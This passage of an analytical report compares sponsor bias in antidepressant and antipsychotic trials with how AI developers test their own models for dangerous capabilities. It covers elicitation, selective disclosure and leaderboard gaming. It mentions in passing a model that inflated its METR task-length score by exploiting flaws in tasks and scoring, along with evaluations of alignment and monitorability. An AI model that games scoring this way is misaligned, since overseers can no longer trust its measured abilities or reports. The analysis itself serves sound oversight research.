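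Some trials were designed to show that a new drug was no worse than an established one, but their criteria would have counted the new drug as equivalent if it achieved just over 60 per cent of the established drug's effect. Some reports described in detail the results that favoured the sponsor and mentioned unfavourable ones in a sentence at the end.

Heres and colleagues stressed that they had no proof that any of these features changed a result. Finding out would require repeating a trial without the suspect feature. They thought most of the features were subtle and saw no sign that the companies had set out to mislead.

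The figure of 27 in 30 is based on physicians' ratings of abstracts, so it reflects how reports presented the trials and may overstate the gap in patients' actual outcomes. The physicians also used a six-point scale with no neutral score, so they had to place a near-tie on one side or the other according to its wording.

Some of the sponsors' wins were probably deserved. *A Meta-Analysis of Head-to-Head Comparisons of Second-Generation Antipsychotics* pooled 78 studies with 13,558 participants and found that olanzapine worked better than risperidone, which in turn worked better than quetiapine. California Healthline's *Older Schizophrenia Medication as Effective as Newer Treatments, Study Finds* describes a US National Institute of Mental Health trial of 1,493 patients. MDedge's *Which antipsychotic do I choose next?* reports that within 18 months, 64 per cent of those on olanzapine had stopped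 taking it, against 74 per cent on risperidone and 82 per cent on quetiapine. Patients stop for many reasons, including side effects, so these rates don't measure only how well a drug works. Still, Lilly's trials, which favoured olanzapine over risperidone, look closer to the truth than Janssen's, though a doctor could not have known that from the companies' trials alone.

Independent trials were not always more reliable. The collection's nine trials without company funding had 9 to 113 patients per group, and trials that small often cannot detect a real difference. Heres and colleagues credited industry trials with better data management, regular audits and researchers who know the drug in detail. Because public money is unlikely to pay for all the trials that schizophrenia treatment needs, they preferred to improve company trials, for instance by asking the maker of the rival drug to suggest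 its dose.

### The same comparison with and without the maker's money

Oostrom used this approach to estimate how much sponsorship changes a drug's measured effect. The main analysis used 509 published trials from two large collections of double-blind studies, which covered 21 antidepressants and 14 antipsychotics. Oostrom compared trials that tested the same pair of drugs, or the same drug against a placebo, but differed in whether a drug's maker was involved. For example, Wyeth funded 14 trials of its antidepressant Effexor against Eli Lilly's Prozac, and Effexor did better in 12. In the three trials of these drugs with other funding, Effexor did better in one.

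For example, in trials comparing the antidepressant paroxetine with a placebo, a patient "responds" if their depression score falls by at least half.

| | Responded on paroxetine | Responded on placebo | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trials with the maker's involvement | 47% | 31% | 16 points |
| Trials without it | 25% | 23% | 2 points |

For this pair, the estimated effect of sponsorship is 14 percentage points, which is the difference between the drug-placebo gap in the sponsored trials and the same gap in the independent ones. Patients on the placebo also did better in the sponsored trials, perhaps because those trials enrolled different people. Comparing the gaps removes the effect of anything that improved results equally in both arms.

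Across all the pairs, a drug did better by 0.17 standard deviations (a measure of how widely results vary) when its maker was involved. The margin of error runs from roughly 0.07 to 0.27. This sponsorship effect was about half as large as the average drug's advantage of 0.35 over the placebo or the weakest drug in its trial. Sponsored drugs were also 28 percentage points more likely to come first in their trial.

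Oostrom's estimate is the closest thing to a causal one in the literature on sponsorship, but nobody assigned the funding at random. The estimate assumes that sponsored and unsponsored trials of the same pair were otherwise equally fair tests. Timing may violate that assumption, because companies run many of their trials early in a drug's life, when lucky results may have helped it win approval. The effect fell to 0.14 when Oostrom adjusted for the years since approval, and further, to 0.10, when larger trials counted for more. It remained statistically significant in both cases.

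The estimate also combines two kinds of comparison. Most trials in the data had some company involvement, and only 54 had none. Where Oostrom could compare company trials with unsponsored ones, the effect was 0.16. Where all the trials of a pair came from industry, it was 0.25, probably because the rival company has an incentive to favor its own drug. The 0.16 figure is a better guide to what happens when an independent tester replaces a developer, while the 0.25 figure is closer to the contest between Lilly and Janssen.

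For antipsychotics alone, the effect was 0.09 and not statistically significant. There were fewer trials of these drugs, so the true effect could still be as large as the one for antidepressants. But Heres and colleagues found the strong pattern in abstracts for these same drugs, and the contrast is another hint that the wording of reports favours sponsors more than the measurements do.

In Oostrom's data, the drugs companies test are more effective than those other funders test, and the drugs they are compared with are weaker. Both differences inflate a simple comparison of sponsored and independent trials. Oostrom largely removes them by comparing trials of the same two drugs, and still finds an effect of sponsorship.

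### How much unpublished trials explain

If companies run fair trials but leave the disappointing ones unpublished, the published record will favour their drugs even though every trial in it is sound. Oostrom had data on 77 unpublished trials, and adding each of them once reduced the sponsorship effect by about 20 per cent.

Many more unpublished trials are probably missing from Oostrom's data. A public registry listed 163 comparable antidepressant trials from 2006 to 2010, and the data contained results for only 23 per cent of them, or about one in four. If each known unpublished trial represents four such trials, the effect falls by about 50 per cent. If every trial in the data, published or not, represents four, and the missing ones resemble the known unpublished ones, it falls by about 90 per cent. Oostrom concludes that publication bias explains most of the effect. This is plausible,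 but "most" depends on assumptions about trials that nobody has seen. The effect was smaller after 2005, when leading medical journals began to require advance registration, which gives the conclusion some support.

The design of the trials appeared to matter little. Sponsored and other trials of the same pair of drugs had similar doses, lengths and numbers of patients, and these features and the patients' characteristics together accounted for about 4 per cent of the effect. However, the margin of error reaches 45 per cent, and the data did not cover how closely staff monitored the patients or what other illnesses they had. Oostrom's result does not support the suspicion about doses in the antipsychotic trials, but it does not refute it either, because three-quarters of the data came from antidepressants.

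### The regulator's files

Turner, Matthews and colleagues (2008), in *Selective Publication of Antidepressant Trials and Its Influence on Apparent Efficacy*, used FDA records to identify trials missing from the medical journals. Companies must tell the FDA beforehand about every trial they intend to use to support a drug's approval, and must later submit the results. The team obtained the agency's reviews of 74 trials of 12 antidepressants, with 12,564 patients, and searched the journals for each trial.

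| FDA's judgement | Trials | Published as positive | Published as not positive | Not published |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 38 | 37 | 0 | 1 |
| Questionable | 12 | 6 | 0 | 6 |
| Negative | 24 | 5 | 3 | 16 |
| Total | 74 | 48 | 3 | 23 |

A doctor who read every journal article would have seen 51 trials, 94 per cent of them apparently successful, compared with 51 per cent of the trials in the FDA's files.

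Journal articles presented eleven trials as positive although the FDA had not judged them so. In each trial, the drug had failed on the main outcome that the company had chosen in advance, and the article highlighted a different result. Nine of the articles left out the original outcome. Someone checking such an article for bias without the original plan would have been unlikely to notice the change. This may be one reason standard checks find sponsored trials no worse than others.

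The drugs' average effect was 0.31 standard deviations in the FDA's data and 0.41 in the journals, which is 32 per cent higher. The FDA's figures for only the published trials average 0.37. So roughly 0.06 of the difference came from leaving out unpublished trials, and 0.04 from how journals presented the published ones.

Turner and colleagues' study separates how a trial is run from how it is reported. It cannot measure the sponsorship effect, because it did not compare sponsored trials with independent ones. When the FDA held companies to the methods they had fixed in advance, about half of their trials failed to give a clear positive result. Companies that were rigging their trials would presumably have had positive results more often. The FDA's reviewers also reached the more accurate figure without running any trials, because they had the full set of results and the original plans.

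Turner and colleagues could not tell whether the authors and companies had held back the missing trials or the journals had rejected them. Oostrom's data suggest the companies held them back. A weak result made publication only slightly less likely for drugs without a sponsor's involvement, but the link was about five times as strong for sponsored drugs. If journals' reluctance to publish weak results were the main cause, it should have affected both groups similarly.

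The FDA's access to unpublished trials also casts doubt on one of Oostrom's estimates. Oostrom calculates that the agency would have approved two fewer of the 30 drugs in the data without the sponsorship effect. But if the effect comes mostly from trials being left unpublished, it should mislead the agency much less than it misleads doctors, who see only published trials. Drugs with inflated results can still work. *Comparative efficacy and acceptability of 21 antidepressant drugs*, which drew on 522 published and unpublished trials, found that all 21 worked better than a placebo, though mostly by a modest amount.

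Reporting has since improved. Turner, Cipriani and colleagues (2022), in an update with the same title, examined 30 trials of four newer antidepressants. The FDA had judged 15 of them positive, and all 15 were published as positive. Seven of the other 15 (47 per cent) were published as unsuccessful, compared with 11 per cent of the comparable older trials by the update's count. Publication in journals inflated the average effect by 0.05, half as much as before, and by almost nothing when the team counted only the doses that the FDA had clearly approved. The team found no reporting bias for the two newest drugs. Because the update covered only four drugs, the improvement could partly reflect which companies made them.

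The update covers only how well the drugs work. The team had earlier found that articles on the older antidepressants often reported serious side effects incompletely or in ways that did not match the FDA's records. The team did not test whether that has changed.

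## How honest testing can still favour the tester

Sponsored drug trials do at least as well as other trials on standard quality checks, yet their results tend to favour the sponsor. This can happen without anyone falsifying data. A tester has to make many choices, most with more than one defensible answer, and a tester who hopes for a particular result can keep choosing the answers that favour it without noticing.

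### Choices made during a test

Testers often draw broad conclusions from narrow tests. GPQA, for example, is a set of 448 multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry that experts with PhDs get right only 65 per cent of the time. *Validating Claims About AI* (Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues, 2025) concludes that a high score mostly supports the claim that a model can answer such questions in those three sciences. It is poor evidence of general graduate-level reasoning, which some developers have cited it to support. The same kind of leap can make a model look safe. If a model fails a written virology exam, its developer might conclude that it could not help anyone make a biological weapon, even though the exam had no questions on rescuing a failed experiment.

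The result also depends on the comparison. In the antipsychotic trials, some companies tested a rival's drug at doses that put it at a disadvantage. Developers running uplift studies make a similar choice when they decide what the comparison group may use instead of the new model. The new model will seem to add little if that group can use last year's AI models, and much more if it has only a search engine. Both comparisons are legitimate, but a developer that always compared against last year's models could report a small increase in risk with every release while the total risk grew large.

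Testers have even more latitude in elicitation, the work of drawing out what a model can do. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) describes a test by the UK's AI Security Institute of how well models attack simulated computer networks. When the institute raised the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens (the fragments of text a model reads and writes), performance improved by up to 59 per cent and was still rising at the highest budget. A tester who stopped at 10 million tokens would have reported the score honestly but understated what the model could do.

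The wording of the instructions, or prompt, can also affect a model's score. Aali, Mohsin and colleagues (2025), in *Structured Prompts Improve Evaluation of Language Models*, tried five ways of prompting six models on seven benchmarks and found that the choice of method could materially change the models' rankings. *One prompt is not enough* (2026) examines models that convert text into numbers so computers can compare meanings. For most of them, the published score was above the median across a range of plausible prompts. The developers need not have intended this, since they may have reported the score from the prompt that worked best during development.

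The wording of a prompt can sometimes reverse a finding. *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt* (2026) covers a method that uses a model's internal activity to measure how well it distinguishes a test from ordinary use. In every family of models studied, the score rose with model size under some prompts and fell under others.

Testers must also decide when to stop. A drug researcher who checks the data at ten evenly spaced points, and stops as soon as the result looks statistically significant, raises the chance of a false positive from 5 per cent to about 19 per cent. In a test for danger, testers may be tempted to stop after the model fails a few times. But a model that succeeds on 10 per cent of attempts has about a 35 per cent chance of failing ten times in a row. Ten straight failures rule out only success rates above about 26 per cent at the usual 95 per cent confidence level.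 A hundred straight failures would lower that limit to 3 per cent, but a team with a launch date may feel that ten are enough.

Analysis can change a result by a factor of two. METR, a nonprofit evaluator, estimates the length of the tasks a model can complete, measured by how long they would take a person. According to OpenAI, METR's first estimate for the model GPT-5.4 was about 13 hours. Reviewers then found that the model had achieved some of its successes by exploiting flaws in the tasks or the scoring, and the estimate fell to about 6 hours. Removing false successes was reasonable, but tests can also produce false failures, for instance when a task lacks a necessary file or the model refuses to attempt it. A developer that hopes for a low score has more reason to examine the successes than the failures, and checking only the successes can lower the score but not raise it.

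Finally, the developer decides how to describe the result and whether to publish it. Halden, the invented developer whose model completed 9 of 40 break-in tasks, could report that number or write that the model "could not reliably break into networks", and both would be true. It could also leave the test out. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026) notes that developers may be reluctant to publish stress tests that point to inadequate safeguards. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026) makes a similar concession about the documents developers publish with their models. It also warns of "safetywashing", in which a company publishes information that makes a system look safe without making it safer.

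Small choices that favour the tester add up. Five choices that each lowered a score by a tenth would together lower it by about 41 per cent, and a reviewer who examined them one at a time might not object to any.

### Picking the best of several tries

Suppose a company runs ten independent trials of a drug that does nothing, and each trial has a 5 per cent chance of wrongly showing a benefit. The chance that all ten give the right answer is 0.95 to the power of ten, or about 60 per cent, so there is about a 40 per cent chance of at least one false success. If the company publishes only one that shows a benefit, readers will think the risk of error was 5 per cent.

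Readers who know about all ten trials can correct for this by demanding stronger evidence. If each trial had only a 0.5 per cent chance of a false success, the chance of at least one false success in ten trials would be back to about 5 per cent. Readers who don't know about the other nine have no reason to make the correction.

In AI, a developer can easily rerun a test, and luck can change the score substantially. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) cites research in which scores on mathematics benchmarks moved by 5 to 15 percentage points when the researchers changed only the random seed, the number that sets a program's random choices.

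The best-documented case is Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard for AI models. Anyone can enter a prompt, read answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. The Arena turns the votes into scores. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) examined data on about 2 million of these contests and found that some developers could test several unreleased versions of a model privately and publish only the score of the version they preferred. Between January and March 2025, shortly before it released Llama 4, Meta had 27 private versions on the Arena. Google had 10, and academic laboratories had none.

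The team then tested how much a developer could gain by luck. It submitted two identical copies of one model without telling the Arena they were the same. The copies scored 1052 and 1069, and four other models ranked between them. Two different versions of a larger model, both serious candidates for release, scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models between them.

LMArena, the Arena's operator, replied in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* that the gap between the identical copies was ordinary statistical noise. That is correct, since each score had a margin of error of about 20 points either way. But a developer that can choose among scores benefits from noise. With that margin, the best of 27 identical copies would on average score about 20 points above the model's true level. LMArena's own simulation gave a smaller gain, around 11 points after 50 tests, because it assumed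 3,000 votes and therefore a smaller margin of error. LMArena added that the gain disappears as new votes come in.

The operator also objected that the critics had confused picking a lucky score with picking a better version. Its technical note, *Feedback on Figure 7*, argues that the gain from picking a lucky score is negligible, and that picking a better version is not a problem because helping developers find their best model is part of a benchmark's job. Picking a better version is harmless as long as the public gets the version that the developer tested, but with Llama 4 it did not. Meta entered "a customized model to optimize for human preference", according to a statement by the Arena's operator quoted by Willison (2025).

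Both sides had a stake in this dispute. Several members of the research team disclosed that they worked at Cohere, a developer whose models compete on the Arena. The operator was defending its own leaderboard.

The researchers asked the Arena to publish all private scores permanently, cap the number of private versions, and treat developers more evenly when choosing which models to show and which to retire. The Arena has adopted some of these proposals. *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026), the Arena's policy as of April, provides for a public list of retired models and a log of changes to its methods. A developer that wants a score listed before its model's full release must confirm in writing that the tested model is identical to the one it will release, and the Arena removes the model if the two differ. Any score from private testing counts as preliminary until enough people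 have voted on the released model. In 2025 the Arena had promised to treat scores as preliminary only when more than ten versions were being tested at once.

Fresh votes correct for lucky scores because the developer cannot choose among them. But a later version of the policy, Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, still lets developers test several versions of a model and receive the results privately. It states no fixed cap and does not require anyone to publish the scores of versions that were never released, so readers still cannot tell how many versions a developer tried.

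### When a low score is the good news

A developer can get a reassuringly low score on a dangerous-capability evaluation by doing less work. It then has no alarming result to hide, because it never did the work that would have produced one. Leaderboards differ because developers want high scores on them and have to do extra work to inflate those scores.

The number of attempts matters especially. Suppose a developer's policy calls for more safeguards if a model can complete a certain cyberattack 20 per cent of the time. The model succeeds on 10 per cent of single attempts, which is under the threshold, but a criminal can try again. If the attempts are independent, the chance that ten all fail is 0.9 to the power of ten, or about 35 per cent, so the chance of at least one success is about 65 per cent. Whether the model has crossed the threshold depends on how many attempts the policy allows,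 which it may not specify.

This calculation assumes that each attempt has the same independent chance of success. An average of 10 per cent could also mean that the model always completes one task in ten and never completes the others, in which case trying again would not help. A tester can distinguish these cases by repeating each task many times and reporting the results for each task separately.

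Retries help an attacker only if failing does them little harm and success is easy to recognise. Someone looking for a flaw in a copy of a program at home can fail a thousand times unnoticed, while someone attacking a guarded network may be caught on the first try. OpenAI therefore recommends that testers consider the expected cost of each success as well as the success rate. If an attempt costs $50 and one in ten works, a success costs $500 on average, which is little for a criminal who expects to steal $1 million.

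### How much to discount a developer's verdict

A reader who suspects bias can still use a developer's report. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a belief on new evidence, shows how much weight to give it. The reader needs to estimate how likely the tester would be to give the same verdict if the system were safe, and how likely if it were unsafe.

In a hypothetical group of 100 safe systems and 100 unsafe ones, a careful outsider calls 90 of the safe systems and 10 of the unsafe ones safe. The outsider's "safe" verdict is right for 90 of 100 systems, so it justifies 90 per cent confidence. A developer with a stake in the result calls 95 of the safe systems and 40 of the unsafe ones safe. The developer's verdict is right for 95 of 135 systems, so it justifies only about 70 per cent confidence.

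| Tester | Calls a safe system safe | Calls an unsafe system safe | Chance the system is safe after a "safe" verdict | Chance it is unsafe after an "unsafe" verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outsider | 90% | 10% | 90% | 90% |
| Developer | 95% | 40% | 70% | 92% |

The last column shows that a developer's report of danger can be stronger evidence than an outsider's. The developer calls 60 of the unsafe systems unsafe but only 5 of the safe ones, so its warnings are seldom false alarms. A statement against the speaker's interest is more credible for the same reason.

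These percentages are invented, and nobody has measured the real ones for AI companies. The gaps in studies of drugs and crime-prediction tools make some discount reasonable, but they don't establish the figure of 40 per cent. Confidence in a verdict also depends on how many systems were safe to begin with. If nine in ten were, a "safe" verdict would give 99 per cent confidence from the outsider and 96 per cent from the developer. Despite that small difference, the developer would pass four times as many of the unsafe systems.

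An outside tester's verdict can be just as weak, because independence removes a reason for missing danger but doesn't provide the time and tools to find it. If a tester with a week's access and a basic set-up also misses 40 per cent of unsafe systems, its "safe" verdicts will be right about 69 per cent of the time, even if it has no stake in the result.

### What to conclude from silence

Bayes' rule also applies to results that a developer doesn't publish. According to a well-known argument in economics, hiding bad results should be pointless because readers will assume the worst.

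Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, gives the example of a seller whose boxes each hold up to 100 apples. The seller knows how many are in each box and may stay silent but may not lie. A buyer who sees an unlabelled box can conclude that it is empty, because a seller with even three apples would earn more by writing "at least three". The buyer can likewise conclude that a box labelled "at least six" holds exactly six, because a seller with seven would have said so. The seller gains nothing by being vague and so states the true number, even without competitors.

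Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, reached the same conclusion about a salesman who can conceal facts about a product but not misstate them. If buyers can detect any omission, they treat it as bad news, so the salesman does best to disclose everything.

Suppose everyone knew that a developer tests whether each of its models can help with biological weapons. A report without those results would alarm readers, so the developer would publish them to avoid suspicion. If AI developers reliably faced this pressure, the public would hardly need disclosure laws.

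The argument depends on buyers knowing how much information the seller has. In Grossman's example, buyers know that the seller has counted the apples. Milgrom acknowledged that his buyers can in effect verify the statement "I have reported everything I know", and he left aside the case in which nobody can check how many facts the seller has. AI safety testing is much closer to that case, because readers often don't know which tests a developer ran.

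Suppose that half of 100 models are dangerous, that a test always gives the right answer, and that developers publish only reassuring results. If they test every model, every model without a published result is dangerous. If they test only 60 per cent, they publish results for 30 safe models, and 50 of the remaining 70 are dangerous. A model without a published result then has a 71 per cent chance of being dangerous. If they test only 20 per cent, that chance falls to 56 per cent, barely above the 50 per cent that readers started with. When some models go untested, readers cannot tell whether a developer hid a bad result or never ran the test. Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, used this kind of uncertainty to help explain why managers withhold information whose release would not affect the firm's earnings.

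Readers can correct for some of this by reasoning about incentives. In the model in Henry's *Strategic Disclosure of Research Results* (2009), a company whose research effort is hidden has to do more research than it otherwise would, and ends up disclosing everything it finds. But readers can only hold a company to that standard if they have a good idea of how much research it would have done, which is hard to have for a new kind of AI model.

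People are also less suspicious of silence than the theory requires. In *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, Jin, Luca and Martin (2021) ran an experiment in which one player chose whether to reveal private information to another. Players revealed favourable information and withheld unfavourable information, and many receivers were not sceptical enough about silence unless they got repeated feedback. People who read AI safety reports get very little feedback, since an undisclosed danger may take years to cause harm, if it ever does.

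Even developers who were completely honest about which tests exist could select which results to present if readers had limited time. In another version of Milgrom's model, the buyer can absorb only a few facts, and the salesman reports the most favourable ones. A sensible buyer assumes that every omitted fact is no better than the worst one reported. Readers of a one-page summary of fifty safety tests could reasonably assume the same about the omitted results.

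### Do AI companies gain from exaggerating danger?

Some critics of the industry suspect that developers want their systems to look dangerous rather than safe. A model that is frighteningly good at breaking into computers sounds like a powerful product, which may attract customers and investors. Alarm about AI could also lead to regulation that only large companies can afford to comply with, which would put small competitors at a disadvantage.

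The suspicion that developers exaggerate has some basis. Salaudeen and colleagues describe companies making sweeping claims about their models' abilities on the basis of narrow tests, and some of those abilities are dangerous as well as useful. OpenAI warns that testers could also overstate how likely or severe a problem is if they attack a model's safeguards with too large a budget. OpenAI stands to benefit from this argument, but it is fair, because a weakness that costs millions of dollars to exploit is a smaller threat than one that costs fifty dollars.

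The direction of the bias probably depends on how a statement affects the company. A general warning that AI may soon be dangerous commits the company to nothing, but a finding that a particular model has crossed a threshold can mean extra safeguards, a delayed launch or fewer customers. A company can also benefit from claiming both that its model is dangerously capable, which advertises the product, and that its safeguards control the danger, which allows its release. If so, exaggeration is most likely in publicity and in tests of abilities that customers want, such as finding flaws in software. Claims that safeguards work, or that a model falls below a threshold, are more likely to be too reassuring.

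The two biases would not cancel out for a reader. Suppose the developer in the table also called 30 per cent of safe systems unsafe, for the publicity. A reader could then be only 67 per cent confident in an "unsafe" verdict, down from 92 per cent. Confidence in a "safe" verdict would also fall, from 70 per cent to 64, because fewer safe systems would receive one.

Exaggerated claims of danger are easier to expose than exaggerated claims of safety, provided outsiders can use the model. A company that says its model can break into a certain kind of network can prove it with one demonstration, which outsiders can try to repeat. But no number of failed attacks proves that a model is safe, because the next attacker may have a better method.

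## How AI companies test for dangerous capabilities

In September 2026 OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, the first model it had rated Critical, the highest level in its safety framework, for cybersecurity. OpenAI wrote the framework, decided which tests counted towards the rating, judged the results and approved the release.

### From framework to system card

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework covers three kinds of danger: biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that speeds up the development of AI. The April 2025 version sets two thresholds for each, High and Critical. A model that reaches High needs safeguards before release, and one that reaches Critical also needs them during development.

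The thresholds describe abilities without giving scores. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, a model is Critical for cybersecurity if, given the right tools and access, it can find unknown security flaws and work out how to exploit them across many well-protected systems, without a person guiding each step. Somebody has to decide how many systems count as "many", how well protected they must be, and which tools are right.

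OpenAI first said that Astra might reach the Critical level. After running more tests, it announced on 1 September that it believed the model reached that level. It released Astra two days later, and OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that the company had significantly strengthened its protections against harmful cyber actions.

Under the April 2025 framework, a group of OpenAI staff called the Safety Advisory Group reviews the evidence and makes a recommendation. The chief executive or an appointee then makes the final decision, which the board of directors can reverse. The procedure does not require an outsider to agree.

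Outsiders ran some of the tests described in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026). The UK's AI Security Institute and Apollo Research, a specialist evaluator, both examined alignment, or whether a model acts as its developers and users intend. The institute also examined monitorability, or how easily someone watching the model could catch it misbehaving.

In November OpenAI released an updated version, GPT-6.2 Astra. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier* (2026) reports that OpenAI again rated it Critical for cybersecurity, and High for AI self-improvement and for biology and chemistry. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) lists the tests used to assess each threshold separately from "additional informational assessments", so readers can see which results could have changed the rating. But OpenAI decides which list a test goes on, and a worrying result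 on an informational test presumably carries less weight.

Stephen Turner (2026), in *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card*, describes three of the newer biology tests. OpenAI ran two of them itself:

- Bio-Probe asks the model to estimate how likely an experiment is to support a given hypothesis. OpenAI collected 21 unpublished results from seven academics, so the model should not have seen the answers during training.
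- EUREKA-Bench asks the model to invent new methods for predicting things such as how stable a protein is. OpenAI grades the accuracy of each method separately from its novelty.

In the third test, which OpenAI credits to Sequitur Research, the model had to modify the DNA of three harmless organisms in a simulated laboratory and design a way to check its work. OpenAI calls all three tests exploratory. It ran EUREKA-Bench out of concern that scientific creativity could lead to threats that are hard to anticipate. That is a sensible reason to test broadly, but a company that doesn't decide beforehand what score would worry it can call almost any score reassuring.

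The Astra rating is a counterexample to the suspicion that developers always find their own models safe. The rating did not prevent Astra's release, which depended on OpenAI's separate judgement that the new safeguards were good enough.

Anthropic made a more expensive decision about its own model, Claude Mythos Preview. It said the model's large increase in capabilities had led it not to make the model generally available, and instead gave it to a limited set of partners for defensive cybersecurity work. The decision brought publicity, but it turned away most of the model's potential customers. A company that always put sales first would probably have released the model.

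### When tests can no longer rule out a danger

Dangerous-capability evaluations are most conclusive when a model does badly. If it can't answer basic questions about growing a virus, it is unlikely to guide someone through making a biological weapon. Once models answer nearly all the questions correctly, the test is saturated and can no longer rule the danger out. A high score doesn't establish the danger either, since a model may answer textbook questions correctly and still be little help in a laboratory.

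In May 2025, Anthropic introduced stricter safeguards for Claude Opus 4 against help with chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, although it had not established that the model had crossed the threshold that required them. It said it could not clearly rule this out, whereas it had ruled it out for every earlier model. Two months later, OpenAI took a similar precaution with ChatGPT agent, which it treated as having High capability in biology without definitive evidence that the model met the definition. Both companies chose caution even though it put them at some disadvantage.

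In November 2026 Anthropic released Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, which are one model with two sets of safeguards. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), anyone can use Fable, but organisations must apply for Mythos, which has looser safeguards in biology and cybersecurity. Anthropic judged that the model had not crossed CB-2, the second of its thresholds for chemical and biological weapons.

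*Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a commentary on the system card, quotes part of the evidence. Anthropic gave participants 16 hours to produce a report with the model's help in one of two scenarios, one about bacteriophages (viruses that infect bacteria) and the other about rare earths. Graders then assessed the reports.

Of the 32 participants, 27 said they could not have completed the task in the time without the model. The graders estimated that reproducing the reports without it would take 15 working days, up from 8.4 for reports produced with an earlier model, Claude Opus 5.5. But no report had ever scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. Anthropic concluded that the model was very good at reviewing research and analysing data, but poor at judging which ideas were new and which technical details mattered.

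By one measure the model's contribution had nearly doubled, but even the best plans remained impractical. Anthropic gave more weight to the plans' impracticality, which seems right, because an unworkable plan is not much use to an attacker however quickly the model produces it. The exercise may still have understated what the model could do, because the teams ran into significant operational problems. Anthropic said these were not necessarily due to the model and had more to do with particular products and tools, so a determined group with a smoother set-up might have done better.

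Mowshowitz agrees that the model did not reach CB-2, but objects that nobody outside Anthropic knows what result would have counted as reaching it. He calls such decisions "a function of vibes" because the company gathers a lot of data, sees that the numbers have gone up, and decides whether they have gone up enough. He thinks this usually produces good decisions, but worries that because each model is only moderately better than the last, no single release may look like the one that crosses the threshold.

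He rejects another of Anthropic's decisions about the same model. Anthropic judged that the model had not crossed the threshold for AI that speeds up AI research, which the company calls Autonomy Threat Model 2. Days earlier, the nonprofit METR had estimated that AI was speeding up research inside Anthropic by a factor of about 1.9, and possibly as much as 3. Whether that speed-up crosses the threshold depends on how the threshold is interpreted, and Anthropic both wrote and interpreted it. Most of the evidence is also inside the company, such as how its researchers spend their time and how much of their work the model now does.

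Companies can reduce testing by comparing a new model with one they have already assessed. In its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, published in July, Anthropic reasoned that Opus 5 was no more capable overall than Fable 5, which it had assessed as posing very low alignment risk, and that Opus 5 had no new worrying tendencies. This reasoning depends on the earlier assessment being sound. By September, Anthropic had raised its estimate of the alignment risk from "very low" to "low", because incidents during cybersecurity evaluations had made it less certain how its models would behave. A company that revises an assessment also has to re-examine every later assessment that relied on it.

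The same episode is a good argument for judgement, because the incidents were not part of any planned measurement of alignment risk, and a company that followed a fixed table of scores could have ignored them. Anthropic has moved further towards judgement. *Section 2*, an outsider's summary of the chapter on these tests in the Mythos Preview system card, reports that the framework Anthropic adopted in February 2026 puts less emphasis on whether a model has crossed a particular threshold and more on overall risk. Anthropic now also publishes regular risk reports covering all its models.

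A fixed score can be a bad rule, because a test may turn out to be too easy, or a model may pass it by exploiting a flaw. Experts who weigh many kinds of evidence can correct for these problems, but they can also unknowingly give more weight to evidence that supports the release date. A reader who sees only the conclusion cannot tell which happened. The more a conclusion depends on judgement, the more it matters who makes it and whether anyone else can examine the reasons.

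### Who ran the tests in 75 system cards

*Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?* maps every evaluation cited in 75 public system cards to the organisation that ran it and that organisation's funders. Developers ran 68 per cent of the 519 evaluations internally, or about 353. Other organisations ran the rest, an average of roughly two per system card.

Developers tend to use the same few outside evaluators. Brundage and colleagues name four private specialists (METR, Apollo Research, SecureBio and Irregular) and two government bodies, one American and one British. Some evaluators receive money from developers whose models they help to evaluate. The rest of the evaluators' funding comes from a small set of philanthropic, corporate and government sources, more concentrated than chance would explain. Most outside assessments cover only what a model can do, not the company's security or internal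 decision-making.

The 68 per cent figure is a count of tests, so a short set of multiple-choice questions counts as much as an uplift study that took months. The figure also does not show who chose the questions, because a developer can run a test that outsiders wrote. The map can include only disclosed tests and funders. If a developer ran a test and left it out of the system card, the true internal share was higher, and the missing result might be the one that readers most needed.

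A high internal share would be expected even if every developer were scrupulous, because developers have the model first and test it repeatedly during training. Industry pays for a similar proportion of drug trials. But Turner's team could use the regulator's files to find out which antidepressant trials were missing from the journals. Repeating that check on these 75 system cards would require a list of the tests that the companies ran but did not cite.

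Kalkar and colleagues write that independent evaluation also relies on the goodwill of a small group of companies, and that limits on time and information raise doubts about the strength of evaluators' findings.

### What developers report about social harms

The largest comparison of developers' and outsiders' reporting on AI models covers social harms such as bias and pollution, but not dangerous capabilities. However, developers were unusually frank with the researchers about why they leave some information unpublished.

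Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues (2026), in *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?*, examined 186 reports that developers released with their models and 248 later sources, of which 211 came entirely from third parties. For each of seven subjects, they scored how much detail a report gave:

- 0 for no evaluation
- 1 for a vague mention
- 2 for concrete results with little explanation of the method
- 3 for enough detail to understand the result and put it in context

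Developers' reporting averaged 0.77 and third parties' reporting averaged 2.64. The gap appeared in all seven subjects.

This comparison favors the outside studies because the team searched for them subject by subject and mostly kept those that had passed peer review. A study found in a search for bias evaluations was almost certain to describe one in detail, while a developer's report scored zero on every subject it left out. The scores also measure only how fully a report describes an evaluation, so a developer could score 3 for a detailed account of a bad test, or of a model that did badly. The study does show that developers often publish little or nothing about harms that outsiders have found ways to measure.

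The averages for four large companies show which subjects they prefer to report on.

| Average detail in release reports (0 to 3) | Google | Meta | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bias and stereotypes | 2.00 | 1.50 | 1.47 | 1.22 |
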